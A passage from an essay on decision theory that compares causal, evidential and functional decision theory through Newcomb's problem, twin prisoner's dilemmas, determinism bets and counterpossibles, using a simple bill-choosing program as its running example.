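
Pearl draws the world as a diagram, with an arrow from each variable to every variable it directly affects. In a small diagram of a beach, the season affects whether it is sunny, while the sunshine and the day of the week affect how many people turn up. To find out whether more people would have come last Wednesday if it had been sunny, we do the following:

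1. Delete the arrows that lead into "sunny".
2. Set "sunny" to yes.
3. Leave the day and the season as they were.
4. Work out the number of people from the remaining arrows.

Steps 1 and 2 are what Pearl calls an intervention. Someone who merely learned that Wednesday had been sunny would think summer more likely. After an intervention, the sunshine is no longer evidence about the season, because the season no longer causes it.

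Causal decision theory values an action by what it would bring about, holding fixed whatever it does not cause. Pearl's method is one way to make this exact. In the notation of MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, the value of an action $d$ is

$$E[U \mid do(D=d),\ O=o],$$

where $U$ measures how much the agent wants the outcome, $D$ is its decision and $o$ is what it has observed. Evidential decision theory has plain $D=d$ in place of $do(D=d)$.

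Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the difference with a choice between a one-dollar bill and a hundred-dollar bill. If we learned that a sensible person had taken the one-dollar bill, we might guess that somebody nearby was buying one-dollar bills for a thousand dollars. But if that person had taken the one-dollar bill in the actual circumstances, they would have ended up poorer.

The same difference rescues the machine that takes the ten only if a cosmic ray has hit it. In a diagram of that case, one arrow leads from the ray to the choice of bill, and another leads from the ray to the $20 repair. Evidential decision theory valued the ten at minus ten dollars, because taking it was evidence of damage. An intervention deletes the arrow from the ray to the choice, so the chance of a ray stays at one in a million whichever bill the machine imagines taking:

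$$V(\text{ten}) = 10 - 20 \times 0.000001 = 9.99998, \qquad V(\text{five}) = 5 - 20 \times 0.000001 = 4.99998.$$

A machine that calculates this way takes the ten. MacDermott and colleagues point out that we could in principle measure such values by finding similar agents in the same situation and telling them at random what to do. The instructions would have to come from outside, so that nobody predicting the agents could foresee the instructions.

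### An action without a cause

Jessica Taylor, who writes about AI alignment, reports that Drescher said Pearl's method models free will and not mechanical choice. The method deletes the arrows into an action, so nothing in the diagram causes it, which is how some opponents of compatibilism picture a free choice. In Drescher's choice machine, by contrast, a mechanism selects the action. A full diagram of the money program would have arrows from its code and input to whatever the gripper picks up. If we delete those arrows and set the gripper to "five", we describe a machine whose program returns "ten" while its gripper takes the five.

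McCarthy and Hayes did this on purpose when they cut the wires. It is usually harmless, but it can go wrong if something reacts to the break. Taylor imagines a demon that destroys the universe if it finds a violation of the laws of physics. The laws always hold, so the demon never acts and should not affect anyone's choice. But an agent that knows it will take the five, and pictures its own circuits in enough detail, would conclude that taking the ten would break a law and end the universe.

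Yudkowsky and Soares similarly object that causal decision theory has an agent imagine a different physical action while its decision-making works as before. Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, replies that causal decision theorists need not imagine this. When they ask what would happen if you took one box, they have in mind a situation in which your decision-making leads you to take one box. This fairly describes how most of them think about people, but for a program it doesn't specify what to change so that the decision-making comes out differently.

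Even the action can be hard to find in a detailed diagram. Soares and Fallenstein note that many transistors, perhaps spread over several machines, produce a program's action, and that somebody has to decide which ones count. They also imagine a computer that might overheat, where considering some actions takes more computation than considering others. A diagram that replaces all the transistors with one variable called "action" may omit the heat they produce while the program considers its options.

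### Three places to make the change

Salamon compared three variables that an agent could set when it imagines acting differently. In Newcomb's problem, they lead to these choices:

- If the agent sets its act, it takes both boxes. The predictor has already filled or not filled the large box, and no arrow leads back to that from the act.
- If the agent sets its inner workings, meaning the circuitry between its inputs and its outputs, it takes only the large box. The predictor scanned that circuitry, so different circuitry would have led to a different prediction.
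- If the agent sets the output of its algorithm, considered as a piece of mathematics, it also takes only the large box. An accurate predictor has worked out the same piece of mathematics, so the prediction would change along with the act.

For the money program, setting the inner workings means supposing that the machine contains a different program, which is possible, while setting the algorithm's output means supposing that this same program returns "five", which is impossible (a counterpossible). Since both lead to taking one box, it may seem perverse to choose the impossible supposition over the possible one.

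The choice of variable doesn't settle what to do when both boxes are transparent. An agent that sees the million and holds it fixed will also want the extra thousand, whichever variable it sets. MacDermott and colleagues trace the advice to leave the thousand to a separate requirement that the agent choose a general rule for deciding and ignore what it has observed. With that requirement, even a theory that used only ordinary causal arrows would recommend taking one box.

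### When the other player is a copy

The reason for considering the output of the algorithm is a prisoner's dilemma between two identical deterministic programs. Each knows that the other is identical, and they cannot communicate. In Soares and Fallenstein's version, the payoffs to one of the programs are:

| | The copy cooperates | The copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| The program cooperates | 2 | 0 |
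| The program defects | 3 | 1 |

Neither program's move causes the other's. An intervention on one move therefore leaves the other alone. Let $p$ be the probability that the copy cooperates. Then

$$V(\text{cooperate}) = 2p + 0(1-p) = 2p,$$

$$V(\text{defect}) = 3p + 1(1-p) = 2p+1.$$

Defecting is better by 1 whatever $p$ is, so the program defects. The copy does the same sum, and they get 1 each.

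Soares and Fallenstein contrast this with how a person might reason. The other player will certainly make the same move as the person, so neither can exploit the other. Either both cooperate and get 2, or both defect and get 1, so the person cooperates. This reasoning leaves out the payoffs of 3 and 0 because identical programs with identical inputs cannot make different moves. The figure $2p+1$ includes a chance of getting 3, which no such program will ever receive.

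Philosophers who recommend defecting, Lewis among them, know that the moves will match. They think you should judge a choice by what it causes, and that defecting raises your payoff by one. The disagreement is therefore about what to hold fixed, which the payoffs don't determine.

The argument for cooperating does not require a perfect copy. Suppose the other player matches your move with probability $q$. If you let its move vary with yours when comparing your options, you expect $2q$ from cooperating and $q + 3(1-q) = 3-2q$ from defecting, so cooperating is better when $q$ is more than three quarters. With a 90% match, one of Soares and Fallenstein's examples, cooperating is worth 1.8 and defecting 1.2.

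Changing the program's circuits in one room would leave the circuits in the other room as they were, so this kind of change doesn't lead to cooperation. That is the right result for some purposes. Soares and Fallenstein say that if you could alter one program after the copying, you should make it defect. If you are writing the code before anyone copies it, you should make it cooperate. The program itself is only working out what its code returns, so it is in neither position.

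### Timeless and functional decision theory

In Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory, and in the functional decision theory that Yudkowsky and Soares proposed later, the agent sets the output of its algorithm. It supposes that its decision function returns a certain action wherever anything computes that function, lets everything that depends on the output change to match, and holds the rest fixed. The agent therefore cooperates with its copy in the Prisoner's Dilemma and takes one box in Newcomb's problem.

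Yudkowsky and Soares considered a way to avoid the impossible supposition. An agent with decision function $d$ could ask what would happen if it used some other function $f$, and then imitate the best $f$ it found. But the predictor in Newcomb's problem has studied $d$, so the prediction doesn't change if the agent merely imagines itself running $f$. For the prediction to match the act, the agent must suppose that the predictor treats $d$ as though it returned what $f$ returns, which again raises the question of what would happen if $d$ behaved differently.

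To apply functional decision theory, you need a diagram with arrows from your algorithm's output to everything that depends on it, and nobody has a general method for drawing one. Soares and Fallenstein list some of the obstacles. Another player may run the same algorithm in a different programming language or in a disguised form. It may copy your move 80% of the time and do the opposite otherwise, so the diagram needs an extra, random variable. The hardest cases are programs that never refer to your algorithm but tend to agree with it, such as a player with a rough idea of how you think. We don't know whether that player's move would change if your algorithm returned something else. We can't test this as we would test a causal arrow, by changing the cause and watching the effect, because nobody can change the result of a calculation.

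MacDermott and colleagues give the partial answer that the arrows depend on what we mean by setting a variable. Suppose two players have the same source code, and each player's machine compiles it into a program the machine can run. If setting your policy means altering the compiled program on your own machine, no arrow leads to your twin. If it means altering how that code compiles everywhere, your twin changes too. An engineer could do this by tampering with the compiler, so the supposition need not be impossible. But that wouldn't affect a player who had worked out your move with pencil and paper, and functional decision theory ought to treat that player as affected too. So stating the operation fixes the diagram, but causal and functional decision theorists disagree about which operation to use.

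Yudkowsky and Soares call the difficulty "technical rather than philosophical". They point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about unproved conjectures, although either the conjecture or its negation is impossible. They add that an agent doesn't need to handle every counterpossible, only questions such as how a predictor's prediction would change. The comparison with mathematicians is less helpful than it looks, because someone who supposes that an unproved conjecture is false may turn out to be right, while the money program may already have the information that it returns "ten" and still need a figure for the five.

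### A referee's objections

Schwarz, who reviewed the paper on functional decision theory for a philosophy journal, thought the gap was more serious. Mathematicians accept whatever follows from an impossible supposition. By that standard, if functional decision theory recommended taking both boxes, which is impossible, the large box would be empty, and it would also contain a million dollars and a round square.

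Schwarz also doubts that an agent could make the supposition and still have coherent probabilities. The agent would presumably remain certain of the basic axioms of arithmetic, but those axioms imply what its function returns, so it would be denying something that follows from them.

Another problem is how far the change should spread. If we suppose that the money program returns "five" when offered a five and a ten, we also have to say what it returns when offered a five and an eleven. If that output may change too, the program might take a bill because of what it would gain from a different offer.

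Schwarz suggests supposing instead that you are the kind of agent who takes one box, which is at least possible. This resembles Salamon's change to the inner workings. It could handle a predictor who had examined you, but it gives no obvious reason to cooperate with a copy in another room. Schwarz would accept this, since he thinks you should defect against a copy anyway.

In his strangest example, someone is deciding whether to have children, and being a parent would make this person miserable. They have reason to think that their father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory recommended against having children, this person would probably never have been born, so the theory recommends having children. In this situation, people who follow functional decision theory have much worse lives than people who follow causal decision theory.

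A commenter replied that the story is inconsistent if every generation faces the same choice, since some ancestor must have come first. Schwarz answered that the father's choice only had to be likely to match, so nothing in the story is impossible. This is a good answer to the charge of inconsistency, but whether the advice is wrong depends on whether someone who plainly exists should care about the chance of never having been born. Defenders of the theory can say they should. Similarly, Schwarz thinks refusing to pay a blackmailer is insane but concedes that he can't prove it from premises both sides accept.

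### Bets on the past and on the laws

The question of what to hold fixed also arises for people in a deterministic world, even without copies or predictors. As Schwarz points out in *Decision-making under determinism*, the distant past and the laws of nature are both outside your control, but you cannot hold both fixed while you vary your choice, because together they determine it.

Arif Ahmed, in *Causal Decision Theory is false*, turns this into a bet. Suzie is certain that determinism is true, and she must now either raise or lower her hand. Let $P$ be the claim that the state of the world on Christmas Day 10 million BC, combined with our actual laws, determines that she lowers it. Her winnings are:

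| | $P$ is true | $P$ is false |
|---|---|---|
| Suzie raises her hand | $10 | −$1 |
| Suzie lowers her hand | $1 | −$10 |

If she lowers her hand, $P$ is true and she wins a dollar. If she raises it, $P$ is false and she loses a dollar. Ahmed concludes that she should lower it.

Causal decision theory recommends the opposite if it uses Lewis's counterfactuals, which keep the distant past and allow a small miracle shortly before she moves. Ahmed words $P$ so that it refers to our actual laws even when we apply it to a world where a miracle breaks them. Whether $P$ is true then depends only on the distant past, and so it would not have changed. If $x$ is the probability of $P$,

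$$V(\text{raise}) = 10x - (1-x) = 11x - 1,$$

$$V(\text{lower}) = x - 10(1-x) = 11x - 10.$$

Raising her hand comes out nine dollars better whatever $x$ is, although she is certain to lose a dollar if she does it. The calculation has the same form as the one with $2p$ and $2p+1$. In both cases, the theory holds a probability fixed while the action varies, so it counts payoffs that cannot occur.

Some causal decision theorists accept the result. Elga says people who take both boxes in Newcomb's problem are under pressure to raise their hands here, because the argument is the same. Schwarz does not share Ahmed's intuition, and complains in *Fixing the Past and the Laws* about how Ahmed introduces the bet. Ahmed first describes the hypothesis as the claim that the past causes you to lower your hand. That claim implies that you will lower it, so whether the claim is true isn't clearly outside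 your control.

The result is harder to accept in Ahmed's other bet, which Elga also used, about whether certain deterministic laws hold. In the version given by McNamara, in *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism*, you win a dollar if you bet correctly on $L$, the claim that they do, and you are almost certain that $L$ is true. With Lewis's counterfactuals, the possibilities are as follows:

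| Situation | Would betting on $L$ win? | Would betting against $L$ win? |
|---|---|---|
| $L$ is true and you bet on it | Yes | Yes |
| $L$ is true and you bet against it | No | No |
| $L$ is false whatever you do | No | Yes |

In the top row, you win. If you had bet against $L$, a miracle would have made $L$ false, so you would have won that bet too. In the middle row, you lose, and if you had bet on $L$, a miracle would have made you lose that bet too. Betting against $L$ therefore wins whenever betting on it would, and also wins in the bottom row. If you give the bottom row any probability, causal decision theory recommends betting against a law that you are almost certain is true.

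### Letting the past vary, or neither

An obvious repair is to hold the laws fixed and let the past vary, as Dorr does. *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking* (Gallow 2022) describes a choice between two bets that causes trouble for this. You are certain that the universe began in state $c$. Bet $a$ pays \$10 if it did and nothing otherwise, while bet $b$ pays \$1 if it did and \$11 otherwise. If you take $a$, you will think $b$ would have paid \$11, because the universe would have begun differently if you had taken $b$. If you take $b$, you will think $a$ would have paid nothing, for the same reason. Either way, $b$ looks better, even though you are certain that $b$ pays \$1 and $a$ pays \$10.

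Gallow thinks that the trouble comes from four plausible claims that cannot all be true in a deterministic world:

- If you had chosen differently, no law would have been broken.
- If you had chosen differently, the universe would have begun in the same way.
- If you had chosen differently, something would have been different.
- If two things would have been true, anything that they jointly imply would also have been true.

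Under determinism, the same beginning and unbroken laws imply that everything happens as it actually did. Lewis gives up the claim about the laws, Dorr the claim about the beginning, and Gallow the principle about implication. In Gallow's method, which is close to Pearl's, one small diagram contains your bet, whether a miracle occurs and what you win. No arrow leads from the bet to the miracle, so changing the bet leaves the laws unbroken. Another diagram treats the beginning of the universe in the same way. Causal decision theory then recommends $a$, as well as the sensible option in Gallow's version of the bet on the laws.

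Gallow admits that anyone can draw a diagram, even one in which cutting his toenails decides a presidential election, so he offers a theory of which diagrams are correct. But his solution doesn't obviously help Suzie. If her hand doesn't influence $P$, a diagram that holds $P$ fixed gives $11x-1$ and $11x-10$ again, and she still raises her hand.

Kment's *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* makes this objection to a related proposal. Williamson and Sandgren's *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory* suggests either using impossible worlds to evaluate counterfactuals or describing the bets differently. Kment replies that these repairs deal with the bet on the laws but not with Suzie's. Sandgren and Williamson had another repair for Suzie's bet, which was to ignore any result that an action could have only by breaking a law, such as Suzie raising her hand and winning.

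Kment answers with a case in which somebody tossed a coin yesterday, with a 60% chance of tails. Raising your hand wins a dollar if $P$ is true or the coin landed heads. Lowering it wins a dollar if $P$ is true and the coin landed tails. Under determinism, you win 40% of the time if you raise your hand and 60% of the time if you lower it. But in this case each action can lawfully lead to either result, so the repaired theory has nothing to ignore and still recommends raising your hand.

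### Assuming that the action is possible

Kment's own rule is to evaluate each action on the assumption that it is compatible with all the facts your decision doesn't affect, including the past and the laws. For Suzie, raising her hand is compatible with those facts only if $P$ is false, so raising it is worth minus one dollar. Lowering it is compatible with them only if $P$ is true, so lowering it is worth one dollar, and she lowers it.

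The rule combines the two standard theories. It agrees with evidential decision theory if you are certain that the past and the laws determine your action, and with causal decision theory if you are certain that they don't. If you are uncertain, it takes a weighted average of the two. By this rule, people who are certain of determinism should take one box in Newcomb's problem, and people who are certain that their choice is undetermined should take both.

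This lets a tiny difference in belief greatly change the value of each option. Suppose that the predictor is 99% reliable and you think there is a 50% chance that the million is there. If you believe that the past gives one of your options a 99.99% chance, the values are $500,000 for one box and $501,000 for both. If you believe that the past makes your choice certain, the values are $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for both. Kment replies that we should expect this jump, because the probability of finding the million, given that an option is compatible with the past, also jumps. This explains the jump, but people who find it implausible will probably still see it as a fault in the rule.

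Kment's rule gets Suzie's bet right but does badly with programs. Suppose the machine with the cosmic rays is certain that the past determines which bill it takes. Taking the ten is then compatible with the past only if a ray has hit it, so the ten is worth minus ten dollars again and the machine takes the five. The rule also fails for the money program if the program knows its own code and input. Those facts are incompatible with its taking the five, so the rule gives the five no value at all.

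### Context, and decisions that may not be real

McNamara argues that what we hold fixed depends on the conversation. Suppose you decline a bet on heads while a truly random coin is in the air, and the coin lands heads. Most people agree that you would have won if you had accepted, so they hold the result fixed even though it came after you declined. McNamara's explanation is that the question at issue is "How did the coin land?", and we should consider only imagined situations where the answer is the same as in the actual one. If the question at issue is whether $L$ is a law, we hold the laws fixed and bet on $L$. McNamara says the theory also gives the right answer for bets like Suzie's.

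This is a plausible account of how people talk, but a programmer would still have to decide which questions are at issue when the money program considers the five. McNamara also wants to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, so "Was the predictor right?" must not be one of the questions at issue there. For two copies, treating "Do they make the same move?" as at issue would be enough to recommend cooperation. The recommendation depends on the choice of question, as it depended on the choice of variable for Salamon.

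In *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, Fusco (2024) replies to Elga's proof that no theory can give the obvious answer in both of his bets. Fusco treats the laws as a kind of predictor and relies on the fact that an option's value can change as you become more inclined to take it. Fusco also rejects Elga's assumption that a causal decision theorist must make suppositions in the same way in both bets.

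James Joyce defends raising your hand in a bet like Suzie's, where you are nearly certain of a deterministic law. As Kment reports the argument, if the law holds, only one option is compatible with the past, so you aren't really choosing, and you should therefore compare the options as if the law were false. Kment objects with a bet on determinism itself. Betting on determinism pays a million dollars if it is true and nothing if it is false. Betting against it loses a million dollars if it is true and wins one dollar if it is false. Someone nearly certain of determinism who followed Joyce's reasoning would bet against it, because that bet pays a dollar more if determinism is false.

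Compatibilists have another reason to resist Joyce's argument, because they think people can make real choices even when the past determines what they choose. (McNamara adds that Joyce, in conversation, limited the point to bets of this kind and did not deny that determined agents can see themselves as free.) Compatibilism therefore counts against one way of avoiding the bets, but it doesn't settle which hand movement Suzie should choose. Ahmed assumes that she is both free and determined, and uses her freedom only to conclude that a decision theory ought to advise her.

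People who agree that a determined agent can choose still disagree about what to hold fixed. Lewis keeps the distant past and lets a law break, Drescher keeps the laws and lets the past differ, and for McNamara it depends on the context. Kment's rule is neutral about compatibilism, so incompatibilists could use it too. In the case of the copies, two compatibilists could agree that each program is able to cooperate but disagree about what to hold fixed, so that one compares $2p$ with $2p+1$ and the other compares 2 with 1.

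## Whether there is a correct answer about the action not taken

People can give different values to an action that a program won't take, depending on what they hold fixed, and nothing that happens afterwards will show who was right. There may still be a right answer, if a statement with an impossible "if" clause can be true or false like any other. Or the values may only be parts of the agent's model, and the agent should keep or replace those values according to how well it chooses with them. In *Two Alternatives to Logical Counterfactuals*, Jessica Taylor argues that an agent can choose without supposing anything impossible.

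### True and false counterpossibles

On the usual theory of conditionals, every counterpossible is trivially true, because its "if" clause holds in no possible world. *The counterpossibles of science* calls this view vacuism and compares it to generalising about unicorns. If there are no unicorns, "all unicorns are blue" and "all unicorns are red" are both true.

Timothy Williamson defends vacuism because it keeps the logic of conditionals simple. He thinks people reject it because they rely on rules of thumb that fail for impossible suppositions. *Williamson on Counterpossibles* (Berto, French et al., 2018) defends the common-sense view that some counterpossibles are true and others false. Scientists seem to share this view. In *Counterpossibles in science: an experimental study*, 86 biologists judged two counterfactual versions of a well-known biological model, both of which begin with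 what many philosophers would call an impossibility, and they consistently favoured one over the other. But Williamson could reply that biologists use the same rules of thumb as everyone else.

Jenny (2018), in *Counterpossibles in Science*, offers an argument that doesn't depend on intuitions. A problem is decidable if some step-by-step procedure gives the right yes-or-no answer in every case. In 1936, Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved that no procedure can decide whether any given sentence of standard logic is valid. Nor can any procedure decide whether a given program will ever halt, or whether a given sentence of arithmetic is true. Jenny argues that these are necessary facts, because a procedure is an abstract object that couldn't have existed if it doesn't. Two statements about these problems are therefore counterpossibles:

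- If validity were decidable, halting would be decidable.
- If validity were decidable, arithmetical truth would be decidable.

Mathematicians accept that if we could decide validity, we could decide halting, but they reject the claim that we could then also decide arithmetical truth. They show this by imagining a computer attached to an oracle that correctly answers any question about validity. The computer can use those answers to decide halting, but not arithmetical truth. Mathematicians say that halting "reduces to" validity and arithmetical truth doesn't, and textbooks explain reduction by asking what else we could solve if we could solve a given problem. If all such conditionals were trivially true, every undecidable problem would reduce to every other, and this branch of mathematics would have nothing to study.

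These statements also cannot be using the logician's "if", the one in Slepnev's proofs, because with that "if", adding to the "if" clause never makes a true statement false. The statement "If validity were decidable, halting would be decidable and arithmetical truth still would not be" is true, but it becomes false if the "if" clause also supposes that arithmetical truth is decidable.

A vacuist can reply that mathematicians really mean "if we had an oracle for validity", and that having one is strange but possible. Jenny answers that the standard textbook relies on an informal idea of reducing one problem to another before it mentions oracles. But he grants that a definition in terms of the information we would be given picks out the right pairs of problems, so a vacuist could adopt that definition and keep every theorem. Jenny's case shows that mathematicians reason productively with counterpossibles,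 but it is less convincing as proof that they have to.

### Which impossible world is nearest

Jenny also explains how to rank impossible worlds, which matters more for a program that needs a figure. Each world is a collection of problems that count as decidable there. If a collection contains a problem, it also contains every problem that reduces to it, and if it contains two problems, it also contains their combination. The smallest collection represents the actual world and contains only the problems that really are decidable. A collection is nearer to the actual world than any collection that contains everything in it and more.

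To evaluate a statement that begins "if validity were decidable", we go to the smallest collection that includes validity. Halting is in it and arithmetical truth is not. In general, writing $D(B)$ for "B is decidable" and $A \le_T B$ for "A reduces to B",

$$\text{if } D(B) \text{ were true, } D(A) \text{ would be true} \iff A \le_T B.$$

The ranking is not arbitrary, because mathematicians can prove which problems reduce to which.

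Jenny's account doesn't help with the money program, though. His worlds differ in which problems a procedure can solve, but not in what the right answers are. Anyone can find out what the money program returns by running it, and it returns "ten" in all of these worlds. Since it never returns "five", the statement about the five is trivially true again. To avoid this, we would need to rank worlds in which a finished calculation has a different result. In one such world, only this output is different and the bill is still worth five dollars. In another, five equals ten and the bills are worth the same. The first seems nearer to the actual world, but no theorem about reducing one problem to another establishes this. Jenny recommends studying counterpossibles one subject at a time, and nobody has yet studied program outputs the way he studied decidability.

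Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, points out that many agents can avoid the problem. "If my decision algorithm returned 'five'" might refer to whichever algorithm the agent has in the imagined situation, which could differ from its actual one. This reading suits people, who rarely know what algorithm they follow. The supposition becomes impossible only for an agent that is certain it runs a particular function and would remain certain while supposing that the function returned something else. A program that has read its own code might be such an agent.

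For such a program, Kocurek suggests treating the supposition as a change in what the program's words mean. The money program could suppose that "C", its name for its own code, stood for a function that returns "five". This also answers Schwarz's worry that supposing the impossible would undermine the agent's probabilities. Within the supposition, even the agent's word "not" may change meaning, while the theorist describing the agent keeps the ordinary "not" and the ordinary laws of probability. But "C" could stand for a function that always picks the smaller bill, or for one that makes an exception of this offer. Kocurek says context determines which reinterpretations are reasonable, so somebody must still supply the program with that context.

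Compatibilism leaves open whether counterpossibles can be false. Lewis was both a compatibilist and a vacuist. He could have accepted Jenny's worlds without changing his reply to van Inwagen, since it is logically possible for a judge to raise his hand.

### Values that belong to the agent's model

Kocurek also suggests that artificial agents could use ordinary machine learning to learn whichever ranking of worlds gives them the best results across a range of typical situations. The ranking wouldn't have to match any independent fact. Yudkowsky treated "could" as a label in a planner's search, and Kocurek's proposal similarly treats "would" as a value in the planner's model.

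The best argument for this view is that the program uses the figure for the five only to help it choose. A reader of Taylor's post gives the example "if the vase had not been broken, the floor would not have been wet". Adding "the vase is not broken" to what we know would create a contradiction, so we first have to delete "the vase is broken" and decide what else to delete with it. The reader accepts that decision as a matter of design, though it might bother a philosopher who wants the sentence to have a single meaning. The money program could likewise delete "I return 'ten'", along with whatever implies it, and keep the values of the bills.

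Demski, replying to Taylor, describes an agent with basic beliefs about what each action leads to. Almost the only rule for these beliefs is that if the agent takes an action and believes it leads to some result, it must also believe in the result. Such an agent could reject the inference that kept the earlier one from crossing the troll's bridge. The rule also lets experience correct the agent's beliefs about actions it takes. If it expects a thousand dollars from taking the ten, it will take the ten and learn that it was wrong, but if it expects nothing from taking the five, it will never take the five and so never correct that belief.

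Two versions of the money program show what it means to judge a model by its choices. One values every bill at face value, and the other does the same except that it values a five at zero.

| Offer | Program with face values | Program that values a five at nothing |
|---|---|---|
| A five and a ten | Takes the ten | Takes the ten |
| A five and a one | Takes the five | Takes the one |

The two models are equally good on the original offer. The absurd figure does harm only on the other offer, which the program may never receive. We can call the sensible model better only by considering what would happen if somebody made that offer.

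### Leong's circle

The same difficulty affects every attempt to justify counterfactuals by their usefulness, according to Leong (2022), in *$1000 USD prize*, a post that offered the money for the best discussion of the problem. He argues as follows:

1. Lewis held that other possible worlds are as real as ours. This is absurd, so counterfactuals are at least partly something people construct.
2. They may be an unavoidable part of how people make sense of the world. Then we can describe them only by using them.
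3. Or people may have adopted them because they are useful. To show that they are, we imagine adopting different ways of thinking, and we imagine a variety of circumstances in which to try them out. Both steps use counterfactuals.
4. Either way, we can't explain counterfactuals to someone who doesn't already have the idea.

Leong considers the objection that using counterfactuals to justify counterfactuals doesn't mean they make sense only in their own terms. He replies that a machine could follow the rules without having the concept of a counterfactual, but we couldn't understand what it was doing, or even describe its rules, without saying things like "if given this string, do that".

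The circularity is less serious for programs than it looks. A programmer can run both versions of the money program on a thousand offers and add up the money each one gets. These are real runs of two different programs, so nobody has to suppose that a program returns something it doesn't. Leong could fairly reply that the programmer still has to imagine offers that may never come. But those offers are possible, so the programmer is using easy counterfactuals about offers to judge the hard ones about what a program returns.

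Testing which model of the action not taken leads to better choices stops working when others respond to the program's code. In a prisoner's dilemma between copies of a program, a programmer working before the copying should make the code cooperate, while one who changes only a single copy afterwards should make it defect. Both are testing which model leads to better choices, but they get opposite answers. We can't use the same criterion to choose between their tests, because we would already have to know which test to use.

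The winning entry, *Some thoughts on “The Nature of Counterfactuals”*, tries to replace the justification with a history in which organisms that reasoned about causes left more descendants, so that kind of reasoning became common. This history describes only what happened, without any claim about what would have happened otherwise. The post concedes that the argument may become circular again when we say that the organisms left more descendants because they reasoned this way.

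The post also sketches a proof that an agent chosen for its results should follow causal decision theory. The proof assumes, among other things, that the agent's code affects the world only through what the agent does. This assumption fails if the code is public, as the post acknowledges, so the proof applies least to the cases people disagree about, which involve predictors and copies. Another reader of Leong's post thought that counterfactuals raise no special problem, since any standard of justification eventually has to rely on itself. Leong accepts that a circular justification may be good enough. But circular justification doesn't help anyone choose between two standards that are each justified by their own criteria.

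Compatibilism permits the view that these values belong to the agent's model. Yudkowsky's version comes close to supporting that view, because he places "could" in the planner's search, but his account of "could" doesn't imply anything about the values. Lewis, also a compatibilist, thought that the facts determine what would have happened, whatever anyone's model contains.

### Denying that there is a fact

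Taylor's example is a robot that reads its own source code, A, and then takes action X. Later it runs A on the same observations and gets X again. When it acted, it believed that it could have taken Y, and it wants to keep believing this. But in a world where it read A and then took Y, A would have returned Y on those observations, and A actually returns X. Taylor doubts that a good theory of such worlds is possible, because any reasoning about them eventually leads to a contradiction.

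One of her alternatives is that the robot takes some actions and sees some results, but there is no fact about what would have happened if it had acted differently. While the robot is still unsure what it will do, it can work out what follows if it takes each action, reading "if" as the material conditional, and take the action with the best guaranteed result.

Taylor's *Subjective implication decision theory in critical agentialism* applies this to the two bills. The program starts with the beliefs "if I take the five, I get five dollars" and "if I take the ten, I get ten dollars". It takes the action it believes will pay more, so it takes the ten. Taylor says the difficulty begins only when we also describe the program and the bills as physical things.

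Slepnev's first commenter noticed that once the program has taken the ten, saying it would have got five dollars from the other bill is no better than saying it would have got a thousand. For someone who simulated the program beforehand, this was already true while the program was still deciding. Taylor says this makes it hard for one agent to judge whether another has chosen well, because the two know different things. The programmer who wants to know how much the money program would have lost by taking the five gets no answer.

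This approach is also open to spurious proofs. Taylor thinks it probably needs the rule that an agent must defy any proof about its own action, and she accepts that the troll's bridge is then a problem. Demski would replace the logician's "if" with conditional probabilities of the kind Hájek favours. He believes that such an agent could handle both the two bills and the bridge, though someone would still have to supply those probabilities.

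G. E. Moore's analysis and Lewis's reply to van Inwagen both depend on facts about what would have happened, so compatibilists who rely on either can't accept that there are no such facts. A compatibilist who thinks that an action is open until the agent has ruled it out can accept that there are none.

### Expecting to find different code

Taylor came to prefer her other alternative, in which an agent's choice affects what it should expect its own code to be. A policy gives an action for every possible series of observations, and a piece of code can implement only one policy. So if the robot had followed a policy of taking Y, its code would not have been A, and it would not have read A. Taylor thinks the robot's mistake was to change its action while keeping what it had learned about its code.

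The money program would reason like this:

1. My code appears to be C, which returns "ten" for this offer.
2. Suppose that my policy is to take the five. Then my code is not C but some other program, D, and I should expect to discover this.
3. D takes the five and ends up with five dollars.
4. If my policy is to take the ten, my code can be C, and I end up with ten dollars.
5. So I take the ten.

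Nothing here is impossible. A proof that C returns "ten" causes no problem, because in step 2 the program isn't supposing that it runs C, so it doesn't have to contradict proofs about itself. The supposition does require a different past, since somebody must have written D and something must have led them to write it. Taylor expects the chain of causes to go back to a different random event, different initial conditions or different laws.

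The program still has to determine what D is. Suppose the sponsor from earlier is giving a hundred dollars to machines built to prefer small bills. The program most likely to take the five-dollar bill may be one with that preference. The money program would then calculate that taking the five yields $105, take it, and get only five dollars, because its code was C.

A reader suggested that D should be exactly like C except that it returns "five" in this one situation, and Taylor agreed that this was one way to carry out her idea. With this D, the money program chooses correctly for both sponsors. A program with a single exception has no general preference for small bills, so it would not earn the first sponsor's bonus, and the money program takes the ten. The second sponsor runs a copy of the program and pays if the copy takes the five. A copy of D would take it, so the money program calculates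 that the five would bring in $105, takes it and gets the money.

The single exception works less well at the troll's bridge, because a special case inserted into the code looks like a dumb reason for crossing. Taylor calls such changes "stupid" and says a troll could punish them.

Demski's main objection concerns a program that faces the two bills many times. Suppose it has taken the ten on every turn and received ten dollars each time. To value the five, it must imagine having code that takes the five in spite of that record. The worlds where people write such code may be odd in other ways too, and the five may be worth more there. If the program gives a 90% chance to the usual five dollars and a 10% chance to a hundred, it calculates

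$$V(\text{five}) = 0.9 \times 5 + 0.1 \times 100 = 14.5,$$

which is more than ten. So it takes the five, and gets five dollars.

The program also wouldn't necessarily learn from this. Demski imagines code that takes the five whenever it has had at least ten turns and has taken the five on at most a tenth of them. If some worlds with that code are very rich, the program will imitate it, taking another five each time its share of fives falls to a tenth. Demski admits that his argument is loose, because Taylor hasn't given an exact procedure for him to refute.

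Taylor replies that it is even stranger to suppose that a perfect money-maximiser took the five, and that it makes more sense to suppose one isn't a perfect maximiser. She is right about which supposition is stranger, but that doesn't settle which gives the right figure. Supposing that we cut the wire to the gripper and send in "five" is strange, yet it gives the right figure. A more plausible supposition can
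give the wrong figure if it changes what is on the table. Taylor expects her approach to have a lot in common with evidential decision theory, which makes this kind of mistake.

Compatibilism allows this alternative but does not require it. The alternative fits Drescher's view, which lets the past vary with the action, much better than Lewis's, which keeps the distant past fixed.

### Being free and running on a computer

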